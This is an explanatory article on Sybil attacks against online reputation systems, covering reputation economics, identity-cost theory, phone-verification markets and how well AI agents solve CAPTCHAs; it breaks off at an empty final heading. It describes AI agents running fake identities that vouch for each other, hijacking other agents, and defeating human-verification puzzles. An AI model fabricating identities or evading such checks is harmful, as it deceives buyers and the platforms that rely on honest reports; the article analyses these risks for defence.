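# Sybil identities run by AI agents and the reliability of online reputation systems

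## How online reputation works and what a Sybil attack does

A reputation system collects reports on past dealings and shows them, usually as a score, to people choosing whom to deal with. Amazon's product stars, eBay's seller feedback scores and Yelp's restaurant ratings all come from such systems. They let strangers trade even when they have no acquaintances in common and may never deal with each other again. They depend on the reports coming from separate people who really dealt with the seller, which buyers rarely check.

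A Sybil attack exploits a system that counts each identity as one party. One actor runs several identities, presents them as separate parties, and so gains influence. Each of these false parties is a Sybil identity. People did this on eBay long before AI agents existed. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that plans a task, carries it out with software tools, and adjusts to the results. One agent can now run many identities with little human labour.

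### One rating, from sale to sale

Suppose Dana sells desk lamps in an online marketplace. A buyer pays $30 for one and gives it four stars. The marketplace averages this rating with the earlier ones and shows the average and the number of ratings beside the listing. Its search engine uses the average, among other things, to rank the lamp when someone else searches for "desk lamp". That person compares the stars and prices on the first page before choosing a lamp. If they buy Dana's, they can rate it too, and their rating is added to the average that later shoppers see.

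Reputation scores leave out information. Reporting is voluntary, and *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports that about half of buyers left feedback in eBay's early years. Sellers received a negative report only 1% of the time. The formula for the score also discards information. eBay let each side of a sale give the other +1, 0 or −1, and its main score was the number of distinct users who had given praise minus the number who had complained, so a customer who praised a seller for ten purchases counted once. Other sites show an average. Neither number shows whether the praise came from $2 sales or $2,000 sales, or who wrote it.

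The next buyer may also be a buying agent, an AI agent that chooses goods on someone's behalf and may also pay for them. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that such agents favour products with higher ratings and more of them. In the experiments of *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), agents responded to ratings far more strongly than human participants did.

A reputation informs buyers about quality and deters sellers from cheating. *Reputation Systems* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2000) explains the first effect with the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". If buyers cannot tell good lamps from bad, they will not pay full price for any lamp. Sellers of good lamps then leave because the price is too low, which lowers the average quality and the price again, until mostly bad lamps remain. A visible record lets sellers of good lamps charge more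 and stay.

The second job of a reputation system is to deter cheating. Suppose Dana sells a lamp for $30 that costs her $18 to buy and ship. She earns $12 if she sends it and $30 if she takes the money and sends nothing, so cheating on a single sale earns her $18 more. But if the cheated buyer can post a complaint that every later buyer sees, and it loses her even two future sales, she forgoes $24 in profit, which is more than she gained by cheating. This works even if the cheated buyer never returns, because the complaint can drive away other buyers. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called the effect of expected later dealings on present conduct the "shadow of the future".

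Resnick and colleagues argue that to do both jobs, a system needs identities that last, feedback that later users can see, and buyers who act on it. They acknowledged that the systems of their day "shouldn't work in theory", since writing a report takes effort and doesn't benefit the writer, and vendors have a strong incentive to manipulate the score. They still thought the systems performed reasonably well.

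### What a good rating is worth

Sellers with good ratings may also be better sellers, so comparing ratings with sales does not show whether the ratings themselves increase sales. Two well-known studies address this problem in different ways.

Yelp rounds a restaurant's average rating to the nearest half star before showing it. A restaurant averaging 3.74 shows 3.5 stars and one averaging 3.76 shows 4, although their customers like them almost equally, so any jump in revenue at the threshold must come from the displayed stars. *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011) applies this method to revenue records from Washington State and estimates that an extra star raises revenue by 5 to 9 percent. The effect comes from independent restaurants, perhaps because diners already know what to expect from a chain.

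Resnick and colleagues ran an experiment on eBay with a dealer in vintage postcards whose account had a score above 2,000 and a single complaint. The dealer listed matched pairs of lots, with one lot in each pair randomly assigned to the established name and the other to one of seven new names with no history. Over 198 pairs, buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established name. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to a little over 18%, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. Most of the earlier observational studies they reviewed also found that praise helps a seller, though three found no effect.

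For a small seller like Dana, an 8% premium on a $30 lamp is about $2.40, which raises her profit per lamp by a fifth if her costs stay the same.

The experiment's designers mention only in passing that one man ran eight seller names for twelve weeks, each with its own email address and page layout, and that nobody wrote in to say they had noticed.

### The attack and its three uses

*The Sybil Attack*, the 2002 paper by Douceur that gave the attack its name, described how one faulty participant in a computer network could present many identities and come to control a large part of it. Douceur also proved that such attacks are almost always possible without a central authority to certify identities. In a reputation system the attack has three main uses, which Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru call self-promoting (inflation), slandering (suppression) and whitewashing in *A Survey of Attack and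 Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*.

Inflation means raising a score with false praise. Suppose Dana's marketplace rounds to the nearest half star, as Yelp does, and she has 40 honest reports averaging 4.1, which display as 4 stars. Eight invented customers who each give five stars bring the average to 4.25 and the display to 4.5. If the marketplace accepts reports only from buyers, the eight identities have to buy lamps from Dana, but most of the money returns to her. AI agents that look up one another's records before dealing can be fooled in the same way. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that registers identities A, B and C and has them report good experiences with its fourth identity, D. Another agent that checks D's history finds three satisfied counterparties.

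Suppression means lowering a rival's score with false complaints. Dana's competitor also has 40 reports, averaging 4.4 and displayed as 4.5. Two one-star reports bring the average down to 4.24 and the display to 4. Suppression took two false reports where inflation took eight, because a one-star report is more than three stars below the threshold and a five-star report is only three quarters of a star above it. Where most scores are high, a false complaint moves the average more than false praise does. It may cost more per report, though, since on a site that requires a purchase Dana has to buy the lamps from her rival. A site could prevent false complaints by accepting only praise, as some designs do, but Hoffman and colleagues point out that honest customers would then have no way to warn anyone.

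Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and starting again under a new one, so the attacker uses identities one after another instead of side by side. If Dana sends out a batch of faulty lamps and her score collapses, she can open a new account and leave the complaints behind with the old one. She also loses the value of any good history. In the postcard experiment, a blank record cost a seller about 8% of the price, so whitewashing is worthwhile once the complaints cost more than that. One or two complaints may not be enough. In a smaller test with 35 pairs of lots, Resnick and colleagues found that they made no difference to what buyers would pay a new seller. However, some buyers may never have seen the complaints, because eBay's auction page then showed only the net score and buyers had to click through for the rest. The researchers had planted the complaints by buying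 from their own new seller accounts and leaving bad reports under fictitious buyer names.

Real attackers combine the three. In *Bazaar*, Post, Shah and Mislove cite an eBay user who opened 260 accounts, fabricated praise for them, and stole more than $717,000 from over 5,000 people. That is roughly $140 per victim and twenty victims per account, few enough for each account to defraud them before the complaints arrived. Hoffman and colleagues describe a longer-running scheme in which some identities trade honestly to rebuild their scores while the others cheat, and then the groups swap roles.

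### Many agents and many votes

Having several identities is not in itself an attack. As Post and colleagues note, a seller may own more than one business or keep separate names for different kinds of goods. A person may also have legitimate reasons to run several agents. Suppose one of Dana's customers uses one agent for household shopping, another for a small office and a third for buying presents, and each orders a lamp. All three sales are real, but the marketplace would be wrong to report three satisfied customers, because it would be counting one person three times.

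On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could confirm only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of nearly ninety each. Reid and colleagues offer this as some evidence of identity fabrication. It may be, but the ratio alone is not conclusive, because a person can run ninety agents openly. Running them would become a Sybil attack if they passed for independent parties wherever the number of participants affects the outcome.

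A Sybil identity also differs from a paid human reviewer. Instead of inventing eight customers, Dana could find eight strangers, refund each of them the price of the lamp, and ask for five stars. Her average would rise to 4.25 as before. A strict rule of one account per person would have stopped the invented customers, but it would not stop these reviewers, because they are eight real people who each bought a lamp through their own account. This trade is also old. Post and colleagues counted 350 eBay auctions selling positive feedback, at prices from one cent to 99 cents. The categories can overlap, since a hired reviewer who works through twenty accounts is running a Sybil attack for Dana.

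For a reputation system, impersonation is a different failure from a Sybil attack. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) uses a single entry in its list of threats to cover both an adversary who runs many individually valid agent identities and one who poses as a single registered agent with credentials it does not control. Suppose someone steals the password of a trusted lamp reviewer and posts a rave about Dana's product. The number of parties is still correct, but the wrong person is speaking for one of them. Better login security would help here, but not against Dana's invented customers, who each log in with their own password. An attacker who hijacks thirty accounts and posts matching reviews from them combines both failures.

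The hardest case involves no deceit. Fifty households each own a buying agent, and all the agents run on the same language model. Each agent buys one of Dana's lamps, misreads the brightness figure on the specification sheet in the same way, and reports that the lamp is excellent. The score is wrong even though each of the fifty votes comes from a different real buyer.

If every pair of reports has correlation r, the average of n reports is about as informative as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Fifty reports with a correlation of 0.3 are therefore about as informative as three independent reports. With a correlation of 1, any number of reports is only as informative as one.

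Using a different model in some of the households helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern: on questions that models got wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. These percentages come from exam questions rather than lamp reviews, so they can't be used as r in the formula above, but they make it unlikely that fifty agents provide fifty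 independent opinions.

Identity checks cannot fix that case, because every identity in it is genuine. Inventing customers, by contrast, used to be limited largely by the labour of opening accounts and writing reviews that sounded like different people. A language model can now write in as many voices as anyone asks for. According to *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes rules for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together, the marginal cost of creating another agent identity is near zero, because an adversary can create thousands with a program. Accounts on established marketplaces still cost something, though the amount varies widely. Whether reputation systems can keep working is an open question, and it depends on which defences still work when identities and convincing writing cost almost nothing.

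## Why cheap identities limit trust between strangers

A reputation system can support only limited trust when new identities are free. Two early papers prove where that limit lies in simplified settings. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies whitewashing, in which a cheater drops one name and takes another. Douceur (2002) studies one party holding many names at the same time. How far their results apply to a real market depends on which of their assumptions hold there.

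### Why punishment fails

Friedman and Resnick use the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of a deal in which each side is tempted to cheat. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. Defecting always earns a player one point more than cooperating would, and always lowers the other player's score by two points.

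In their version, a large population plays repeated rounds with randomly chosen partners. After each round, a fixed share of the players, called the exit rate, leaves for good and is replaced by the same number of new players. Nobody knows in advance when they will leave. Everyone can look up what each name has done in the past, but players can change names for free between rounds, and nobody can tell a renamed player from a newcomer.

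Suppose each player has a 10% chance of leaving after each round, and so stays for ten rounds on average. If names were permanent, punishing only the cheater would be enough to deter cheating. Everyone would cooperate, except with a player who broke this rule in the previous round. A cheater would gain 1 point now and lose 2 in the next round if still playing, which has a 90% chance. The expected loss of 1.8 points is larger than the gain, so players would do better not to cheat.

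When players can change names freely, the same cheater takes the extra point, switches to a new name, and meets players who cooperate because that name has no bad record. The expected loss falls from 1.8 points to zero. Someone who does this every round earns 2 points a round, while honest players earn 1.

Since nobody can find the cheater, the remaining threat is to punish everyone. Suppose all players stop cooperating forever as soon as anyone defects. A cheater would gain 1 point and lose a point in every later round, nine points on average. This would sustain full cooperation even with free names, but only if nobody ever defected by mistake. Friedman and Resnick assume that players occasionally do the opposite of what they intended, for example because a connection drops, or that a few malicious players enjoy causing trouble. If 1% of moves go wrong and 1,000 people are playing, about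 ten accidental defections happen in the first round, and cooperation ends. A forgiving version, in which everyone defects for a few rounds and then cooperates again, also fails in large populations because someone makes a new mistake in almost every round.

### Paying dues

The rule that works makes a new name worth less than an old one. Established players with clean records cooperate with each other, and newcomers cooperate with everyone, but established players sometimes defect against newcomers. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues". Everyone learns from a public random signal at the start of each round whether dues apply, so defecting against a newcomer when they do doesn't count as misconduct. Everyone defects against a player who breaks these rules, so that player can do no better than take a new name and start again as a newcomer.

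At a 10% exit rate, dues have to apply in about 58% of rounds to cancel an established player's gain from cheating and restarting under a new name. Cheating brings 1 extra point. The player has a 90% chance of still being there in the next round, now as a newcomer. If dues apply in that round, there is a 90% chance that the player meets an established player, who defects, leaving the player 2 points worse off than under the old name. There is a 10% chance that the player meets another newcomer and loses 1 point, because under the old name the player would have collected dues. The average loss is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 points. Multiplying this by the 58.5% chance that dues apply and the 90% chance of still being there gives an expected loss of 1 point, which equals the gain. In general, for a large population with few mistakes and an exit rate of a, dues must apply in a fraction 1 / ((1 −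 a)(2 − a)) of rounds.

Honest newcomers also owe dues because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheaters. At a 10% exit rate, a newcomer can expect about −0.05 points in the first round instead of 1. They later recover half of this loss by collecting dues from others. Over an average stay of ten rounds, the net loss is about half a point out of ten, or 5%. At a 20% exit rate, the net loss rises to 11% because newcomers are involved in more of the meetings. Above an exit rate of about 38%, the formula requires dues more often than every round, so players come and go too fast for dues to deter anyone.

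Friedman and Resnick point to real customs that work like this. Some eBay sellers waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods but sent them to established buyers at once. Among traders of *Magic* playing cards, those with no reputation had to post their cards first. In the eBay postcard experiment, buyers demanded a discount of about 8% from unknown sellers, which can also be read as dues.

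If Dana cheats one buyer and then restarts under a new identity, selling eight lamps at that discount wipes out her $18 gain. If she cheats twenty buyers before the first complaint appears, she has to sell 150 lamps at the discount before her gain is gone. The dues a market needs therefore depend on how much a seller can take before anyone notices, which the one-deal-per-round game leaves out.

Distrust also does harm that points don't measure. Friedman and Resnick describe an online support group for parents of premature babies, with about 400 members, where a girl called Kim, who said she was 15, deceived members for months. Afterwards, members had to give a coordinator information to verify that they were parents of premature babies. Some stopped posting, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

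### Why no other rule does much better

Friedman and Resnick prove that no cleverer rule can do much to spare honest newcomers. Their theorem is about equilibria, which are sets of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. It covers any exit rate below 30% and any average payoff above what dues-paying achieves, which is about 0.947 points a round at a 10% exit rate. No equilibrium reaches that higher payoff if mistakes are rare enough and the population is large enough that many still happen in every round.

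The proof has two main steps. First, established players must expect to earn more than newcomers on average, by enough to outweigh the one-point gain from cheating, or somebody would cheat and return under a new identity. Second, the most efficient way to create that gap is for established players to defect against newcomers. Every defection lowers the combined payoff by one point, but this kind gives the established player one more point and the newcomer two fewer, which widens the gap between them by three. Starting newcomers on low-stakes deals is less efficient because it lowers their payoffs without raising those of established players.

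Charging newcomers dues only after a round in which someone cheated could work in a small, careful group, but it makes little difference in a large one. If 1,000 players each defect by mistake 1% of the time, the chance of a round without any defection is about 1 in 23,000, so newcomers would pay dues almost every round. Raising the dues in proportion to the number of defections doesn't help much either, because one more defection among many barely changes the total and so deters nobody.

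The theorem covers only large populations in which some mistakes happen and newcomers cannot prove that they are new. It doesn't fix the size of the loss, which is much larger than 5% under some assumptions. *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* (Feldman and Chuang, 2005) models a population in which strategies that score above average spread. Whitewashers defect in every meeting and then change names. Their opponents look up other players' records and help a stranger only with some fixed probability. These opponents can win only if that probability is below one half, and even then they don't always win. Once the whitewashers have died out, welfare is proportional to the same probability, so a population that helps strangers 40% of the time gets 40% of what full trust would have brought.

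The difference seems to come mainly from how each model keeps its records. In Feldman and Chuang's model, refusing a stranger is recorded like any other refusal, so cautious players get bad records and others then refuse them. In Friedman and Resnick's model, players can see when a defection was only the collection of dues. A system that records why someone turned a stranger away should therefore lose less. The one-half threshold also depends on how many players begin with good records. It holds if half do. If all do, the cautious players can sometimes win while trusting strangers more often, and if none do, the whitewashers always win.

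The results of a laboratory experiment fit the theory but are less pessimistic. *Identity changes and the efficiency of reputation systems* (Wibral, 2015) compared a market in which sellers could erase their ratings with one in which they couldn't. When sellers could erase their ratings, buyers trusted them less, especially if they were new, and sellers were less trustworthy. But Wibral reports that buyers still made a positive return on what they invested, and that sellers appeared more trustworthy than in a market with no reputation system.

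### Charging for names

An alternative to dues is a fee for each new name. Dues destroy a point every time someone collects them, while a fee only moves money from one person to another. Friedman and Resnick first consider sharing the fees among the current players, so that a typical player gets back what they paid. But this gives people a reason to stay after they have lost interest, just to collect their share, and anyone who expects to leave early can expect to get back less than they paid.

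If the operator keeps the fees or gives them to charity, those problems disappear, but the fee now shuts people out. Friedman and Resnick illustrate this with poor players, who value a dollar at 1 point, and wealthy players, who value it at 0.01. With an exit rate of 10%, taking part is worth about 10 points over an average stay. A cheater who restarts has a 90% chance of paying the fee again, so about $1.11 is enough to deter a poor player, but deterring a wealthy one takes about $111. No poor player would pay that for something worth $10 to them. At a fee of $10, the most a poor player would pay, a wealthy cheater gains 1 point each time and loses only about 0.1.

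This is a serious problem for reviews. A shopper who opens an account to write one unpaid review gains little from it, so even a small fee may be too much. A seller buying false praise may expect a large return on each account, which makes the seller wealthy in the model's sense. The model's poor and wealthy players are hypothetical, but commercial attackers probably do gain more from each account than honest reviewers.

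Friedman and Resnick also considered a bond, a deposit that a player loses for misbehaving. They preferred fees because a bond needs a central authority to judge who misbehaved, and many internet users distrusted such authorities. Making registration slow and tedious instead of expensive wastes the time of everyone who registers.

Charging for each name also relies on attackers paying for each one. In *Identity Amortization*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) show how this fails when one purchase supports several identities. Their example uses 2013–14 prices for verifying Google accounts by phone. A verification code for one account cost 14 cents, while a SIM card cost 14 to 42 cents and its phone number could serve at least five accounts. Including about half a cent of other costs per account, an honest user with one account paid 14.6 cents. An attacker who bought SIM cards in bulk paid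 9 cents per account at the higher card price and 3.4 cents at the lower one.

Raising the price of codes by a cent can therefore cost an honest user a cent more and an attacker using SIM cards nothing extra. Maleki and colleagues find that limiting the number of accounts per phone number works better. At the higher card price, a limit of three accounts removes the attacker's whole discount without changing the cost for a user with one account. Their model leaves out the inconvenience to families and others who share a number.

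### Telling two names apart

Friedman and Resnick's players use one name at a time, while Douceur considers parties that use many at once. Douceur asks how a computer that knows others on a network only through their messages could establish that two names belong to different parties. The model's assumptions favor the defender, since every message gets through and attackers can't break encryption. The attack succeeds even under these assumptions, so it should also succeed on real networks, where conditions are worse for the defender.

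A computer can learn about others from a trusted agency, from its own tests, or from other parties that vouch for them. Without the agency, it has only the last two. A useful test requires something one party could not do twice at once, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit. Douceur proves four lemmas about how these checks fail.

Unequal resources let one attacker pass as many members. Suppose a website sets a puzzle that the slowest honest member's phone can just finish in a minute. An attacker whose computer is ten times as fast can solve ten puzzles in that minute and pass as ten members. In general, an attacker with n times the resources of the weakest member the site must admit can present n identities. The site doesn't control this ratio, and if it makes the puzzle harder, it shuts out the slow phone, much as a high fee shuts out people who can't afford it.

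According to the second lemma, that ratio limits the number of identities only if everyone takes the test at the same moment. If the site tests members one after another, a single slow phone can pass the one-minute puzzle 1,440 times a day under 1,440 names, because it is free again after each test. Storage is a partial exception, because the site can make each member hold a large block of unique data and request random pieces of it for as long as the membership lasts. But honest members would then have to give up most of their disk space.

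Vouching doesn't remove these limits. Under the third lemma, if a site admits anyone vouched for by three accepted members, three colluding members can bring in as many fake ones as they like. A lone attacker with four times the minimum computing power can do the same by passing the puzzle under several names, then using those names to vouch for the rest, which need no more computing power.

The fourth lemma applies even to an attacker who has one ordinary phone and no accomplices. Suppose 1,000 honest members test newcomers whenever it suits them, and the site admits anyone ten of them vouch for. The attacker takes the test for ten members as Ann, then for ten others as Bob, and so on. After going through all 1,000, the attacker holds 100 names. Five such attackers would hold 500 names, a third of the enlarged membership. To prevent this, all the members would have to run their tests at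 the same time.

Without a central authority, a system could ensure that identities are distinct only if all parties had nearly equal resources, it tested all identities at the same time, and more parties vouched for each newcomer than there are bad parties. Douceur argues that large systems cannot meet any of these conditions in practice and concludes that they need an authority to keep track of who already has an identity.

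### The hidden authority

Many systems that seem to work without an authority implicitly rely on one. One of Douceur's examples is CFS, a storage system that identified each computer partly by its internet address. This limited Sybil attacks only because ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, kept those addresses scarce. Another example, the EMBASSY platform, relied on secret keys that a company built into its devices. Such reliance is risky because the authority may change its rules for its own reasons. Douceur pointed out that a proposed privacy feature for the next generation of internet addresses would undo much of the central control that CFS depended on.

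The company that runs Dana's marketplace could act as the authority, but running the site doesn't tell it who its customers are. If it asks only for a phone number, it relies on phone companies the way CFS relied on ICANN, and phone companies never promised to give each person only one number.

Mohaisen and Kim (2013), in *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses*, survey the replies to Douceur and sort them into certification, resource tests and methods based on social networks. They think central certification may be the only method that can eliminate the attack, and that resource tests only make it harder. Resource tests offer less protection when an attacker needs few identities, as is the case with reviews. According to Mohaisen and Kim, at most about 1% of users vote on any one item in a realistic recommendation system. On a site with 100,000 honest users, an attacker with 1,001 identities could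 outvote the honest users on any item. A resource test that cut the attacker's false identities from a million to two thousand would still leave enough to do this.

Friedman and Resnick proposed a certificate that gives each person one lasting pseudonym in each community, which an authority can do without publishing people's names. In their model, this restores full cooperation without charging newcomers anything. *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology* (Makridis, 2026) extends their reasoning to abuse in online discussions. In this model, people misbehave less when new identities are harder to get and when they value good standing more, and communities then have less need to distrust newcomers. But checks that discourage participation make the community smaller.

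South Korea tried a cruder form of identity verification, requiring large websites to verify the civil identity of anyone who posted and to store the records. Commenting fell, but there was no convincing evidence that malicious posts had fallen much. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012. Makridis sees this as an argument against storing identity data centrally, not against private verification.

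### What automation changes

Neither result depends on AI. Friedman and Resnick's argument requires only one person with a new email address, and Douceur's second and fourth lemmas require only one ordinary phone. Cheng and Friedman later proved a related impossibility result for reputation scores that treat all participants alike. Designers still treat both earlier limits as fixed. For example, *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) assumes that identities in an open network are essentially free and that distrust of newcomers is an inherent social cost. Automation instead weakens the assumptions that made partial remedies work.

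Douceur's paper opens with a remark by the media scholar Judith Donath that people can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". Douceur thought it unrealistic to assume that computers have roughly equal resources, but people's time and energy came close to meeting that condition. One person's computer may be a thousand times as powerful as another's, but nobody has a thousand times as many hours in the day. Operators can now pay for AI agents to keep up false customers, so those with more money can maintain more identities. Testing everyone at once is also somewhat less effective, because a program, unlike a person, can hold a hundred conversations at the same time.

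*Human Challenge Oracle* (2026) proposes restoring a limit on how many identities one person can run by requiring each identity to complete timed tasks that only people can do. If a person can finish five tasks in one time window, keeping 200 identities active takes at least 40 people, and the number of people needed grows in proportion to the number of identities. The scheme needs tasks that AI systems can't do, and these are getting harder to find. The people who solve the tasks also need not know they are helping an attacker. Mohaisen and Kim describe attackers who copied such puzzles onto their own websites, where visitors solved them to get access.

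Dues have a different weakness. They deter cheating because a newcomer pays them to somebody else. If Dana's new accounts can build their records by trading with her other accounts, she pays the dues to herself and can keep a stock of aged accounts ready for use. Assigning trading partners at random would prevent this, but in real markets people choose their partners. A waiting period for new accounts is an even weaker deterrent, since software can wait out the period on a thousand accounts as easily as on one.

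Friedman and Resnick also assume that the public record of past deals is true, and they set aside whether players would report honestly. That assumption looks weak for AI agents. According to *AgentValve* (2026), feedback in the public registries built on ERC-8004, a blockchain standard for AI agents, rarely includes any declared evidence that a transaction took place.

Their players also can't choose when to leave, and every deal in their game has the same stakes. An operator can plan its exit and wait for the largest deal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this situation. In the model, a better and longer record brings an agent more business. In each period the agent either serves its customers and earns a fee on that business, or steals part of the money entrusted to it and restarts with almost no reputation. A better reputation increases both the future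 income the agent would lose by cheating and the amount it can steal.

Whether a better reputation strengthens an agent's reason to be honest or its temptation to steal depends on how much it values future income. In the baseline example, the agent earns 6% of the business it handles and could steal 70%. If income loses 5% of its value with each period of delay, future fees are worth 120% of one period's business, and a better reputation strengthens the case for honesty. If income loses 10%, future fees are worth only 60%, less than the agent could steal, so the temptation grows as its reputation improves. Buyers who rely on good ratings would then be exposed to the agents with the most reason to betray them. Comparing future fees with what the agent could steal is a rule of thumb that holds when reputations change slowly and the agent has posted no deposit.

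Gatta and colleagues find that deposits which a cheating agent forfeits reduce the range of reputations at which cheating is profitable. But deposits also tie up honest agents' money, and in the model those agents respond by providing lower quality. Although whitewashers restart by choice, forcing a caught agent to restart from nothing generally deters it more than letting it keep its old identity with a damaged rating. This is because a new identity in the baseline example attracts only 1% of the business of one with a perfect record. The deterrent therefore also depends on newcomers being at a disadvantage, and it would shrink if an agent could inflate the record of its next identity in advance, which Gatta and colleagues leave for later work.

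Certification is the remedy that depends least on labour or patience, but the authority must decide what to certify. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that methods for establishing that someone is a unique human, such as biometric scans, don't carry over to software that anyone can easily copy. Two copies of an agent could hold separate certificates and still serve one operator. Certified agents can also come under someone else's control without anyone noticing. Reid and colleagues note that an attacker can compromise other parties' agents and make them act on its behalf, without registering new ones. The authority would have to certify operators rather than agents to catch the copies, and it would still miss the hijacked agents.

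## What a fake identity costs, and what AI agents change

Where no authority certifies who is behind an account, the cost of creating fake accounts is the main limit on a Sybil attack. In Friedman and Resnick's model, each new name carries a single fee. A fake customer convincing enough to fool a marketplace has several costs, and AI agents have cut some of them to almost nothing while leaving others unchanged.

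### When an attack pays

An attacker's first expense is signing up (S). The site may check a phone number or an email address, and may set a puzzle meant to keep software out. The account then needs a believable history (H), which may mean months of ordinary activity or, on a site that accepts reports only from buyers, a purchase. Someone has to write the report (W) and keep the account in use each month (U) by logging in and answering messages. The site will also ban some accounts, and the attacker loses whatever went into them.

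If the attacker needs N reports to survive and the site bans a share p of the accounts, the attacker has to create N / (1 − p) of them. Over T months, the attack is profitable if

V > N × (S + H + W + U × T) / (1 − p)

where V is the extra profit that the reports bring. When the attacker uses the cheapest means available, the right-hand side is the attack cost, the least an attacker must spend to move a score to a chosen level. A ban rate of 50% doubles it, and a rate of 90% multiplies it by ten. Fines would raise it further. The formula assumes that bans come after the attacker has paid for everything, so it overstates the cost on a site that catches false accounts at sign-up.

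*Fortytwo* (2025) uses a similar inequality for a proposed network in which AI models rank one another's answers and share a reward. It compares a Sybil attacker's revenue with the cost of entry tests and running the models, plus the reputation lost when caught. The network also multiplies an identity's reward by exp(−λc) for each other identity it seems to be colluding with, where c measures how much the two support each other and λ sets the severity of the penalty. With λ = 10 and c = 0.1, one accomplice leaves an identity with 37% of its reward, and seven leave it with less than 0.1%. In the simulations, no attacker with more than one identity could break even when λ was above 10 and entry cost far more than operation. But the penalty depends on detecting the mutual support, and an agent that can make eight accounts behave differently would keep c low.

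### Phone numbers

The best data on the price of opening a fake account come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the market for text-message verification. Vendors keep thousands of SIM cards. A customer enters one of the vendor's numbers when opening an account, the site texts a code to it, and the vendor passes the code to the customer. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the paper in *Science* that introduced the index, covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

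The price of verifying a fake account varies widely by country. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, one verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia in the year to July 2025, but 26 cents in the United States and 10 cents in Britain. The researchers attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. These protect a platform only if the number's country matters there. WhatsApp shows users' phone numbers, so an attacker who wants to pass as local needs a local number. Verification there averaged $1.02, compared with global averages of 12 cents for Amazon and 8 cents for Shopify. On a marketplace that accepts foreign numbers, an attacker can use one from a cheaper country.

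The advertised price differs from the actual cost of a fake account because verification attempts can fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large vendor and over 90% with another. Much of the difference came from virtual numbers, which platforms have learned to recognise, while a number from a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's.

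AI has had little to do with the low price of phone verification. The Google account codes in Maleki and colleagues' study of phone verification cost 14 cents in 2013–14, close to the price of an Amazon code a decade later. Numbers are cheap because sellers reuse them across platforms. Anton Dek, who co-led the Cambridge study, points out that one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. This weakens the limit on accounts per number that Maleki and colleagues recommend. A marketplace can limit each number to one account on its own site, but the vendor can still spread the cost of the card over every other site that accepts it.

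In an October 2025 raid on a SIM farm network, carried out mostly in Latvia, police seized 1,200 SIM boxes and 40,000 active SIM cards, according to ITPro's *Europol takes down SIM farm network that scammed thousands of victims*. CyberScoop reported that they also took hundreds of thousands of other cards and had traced more than 49 million accounts to the group. Even if the group had used a million cards, each would have served about 49 accounts on average.

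### Tests for being human

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. It adds almost nothing to the cost of signing up, because attackers can pay people to solve it. In the 2013–14 prices that Maleki and colleagues use, a thousand solutions cost 70 cents. At those prices, replacing the workers with an AI model barely changes the attacker's budget, but it lets an agent open accounts without sending the puzzle to a person.

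Agents have become much better at solving CAPTCHAs, though unevenly. In 2025, the best agent in *Open CaptchaWorld* solved 40.0% of the puzzles, compared with 93.3% for people. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* tested three models on a Google CAPTCHA, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded 60% of the time. In June 2026, Song, Su and colleagues reported in *HLL* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an average success rate of 90.0% across ten kinds of puzzle on uncluttered pages.

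Song and colleagues then made eight of the ten kinds of puzzle stricter. A correct answer counted only if the clicks and drags that led to it fitted the puzzle, for example a continuous drag of a slider. On these eight, Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 88.0% to 23.8%, and the best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 45.0%. The stricter puzzles stopped most attempts, but an attacker needs only one success per account. If the site allows retries, a 45% success rate means about two tries per account on average.

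In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, Liu, Luo and colleagues designed 27 new kinds of puzzle around things that agents do badly, such as following moving objects. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles, taking 31 seconds on average. The best agent solved 5.9% and spent $6.02 per puzzle, or about $102 per success. But an attacker can hire a person instead, and at $3 an hour, 31 seconds of work costs under three cents. A puzzle that defeats every agent would therefore leave attackers paying people to solve it, as they paid people to solve CAPTCHAs in 2013.

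The gap may not last either, since newer models have replaced the ones in both studies. *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 finished all 48 levels of a browser game that parodies CAPTCHAs, including one that involves parking a car. The game isn't a security product, and strong models still fail simple tests. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026), published the same month, quotes an account of a restricted Claude model that spent so long going over the same images to find the odd shape out that the test expired.

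### Writing, personas and upkeep

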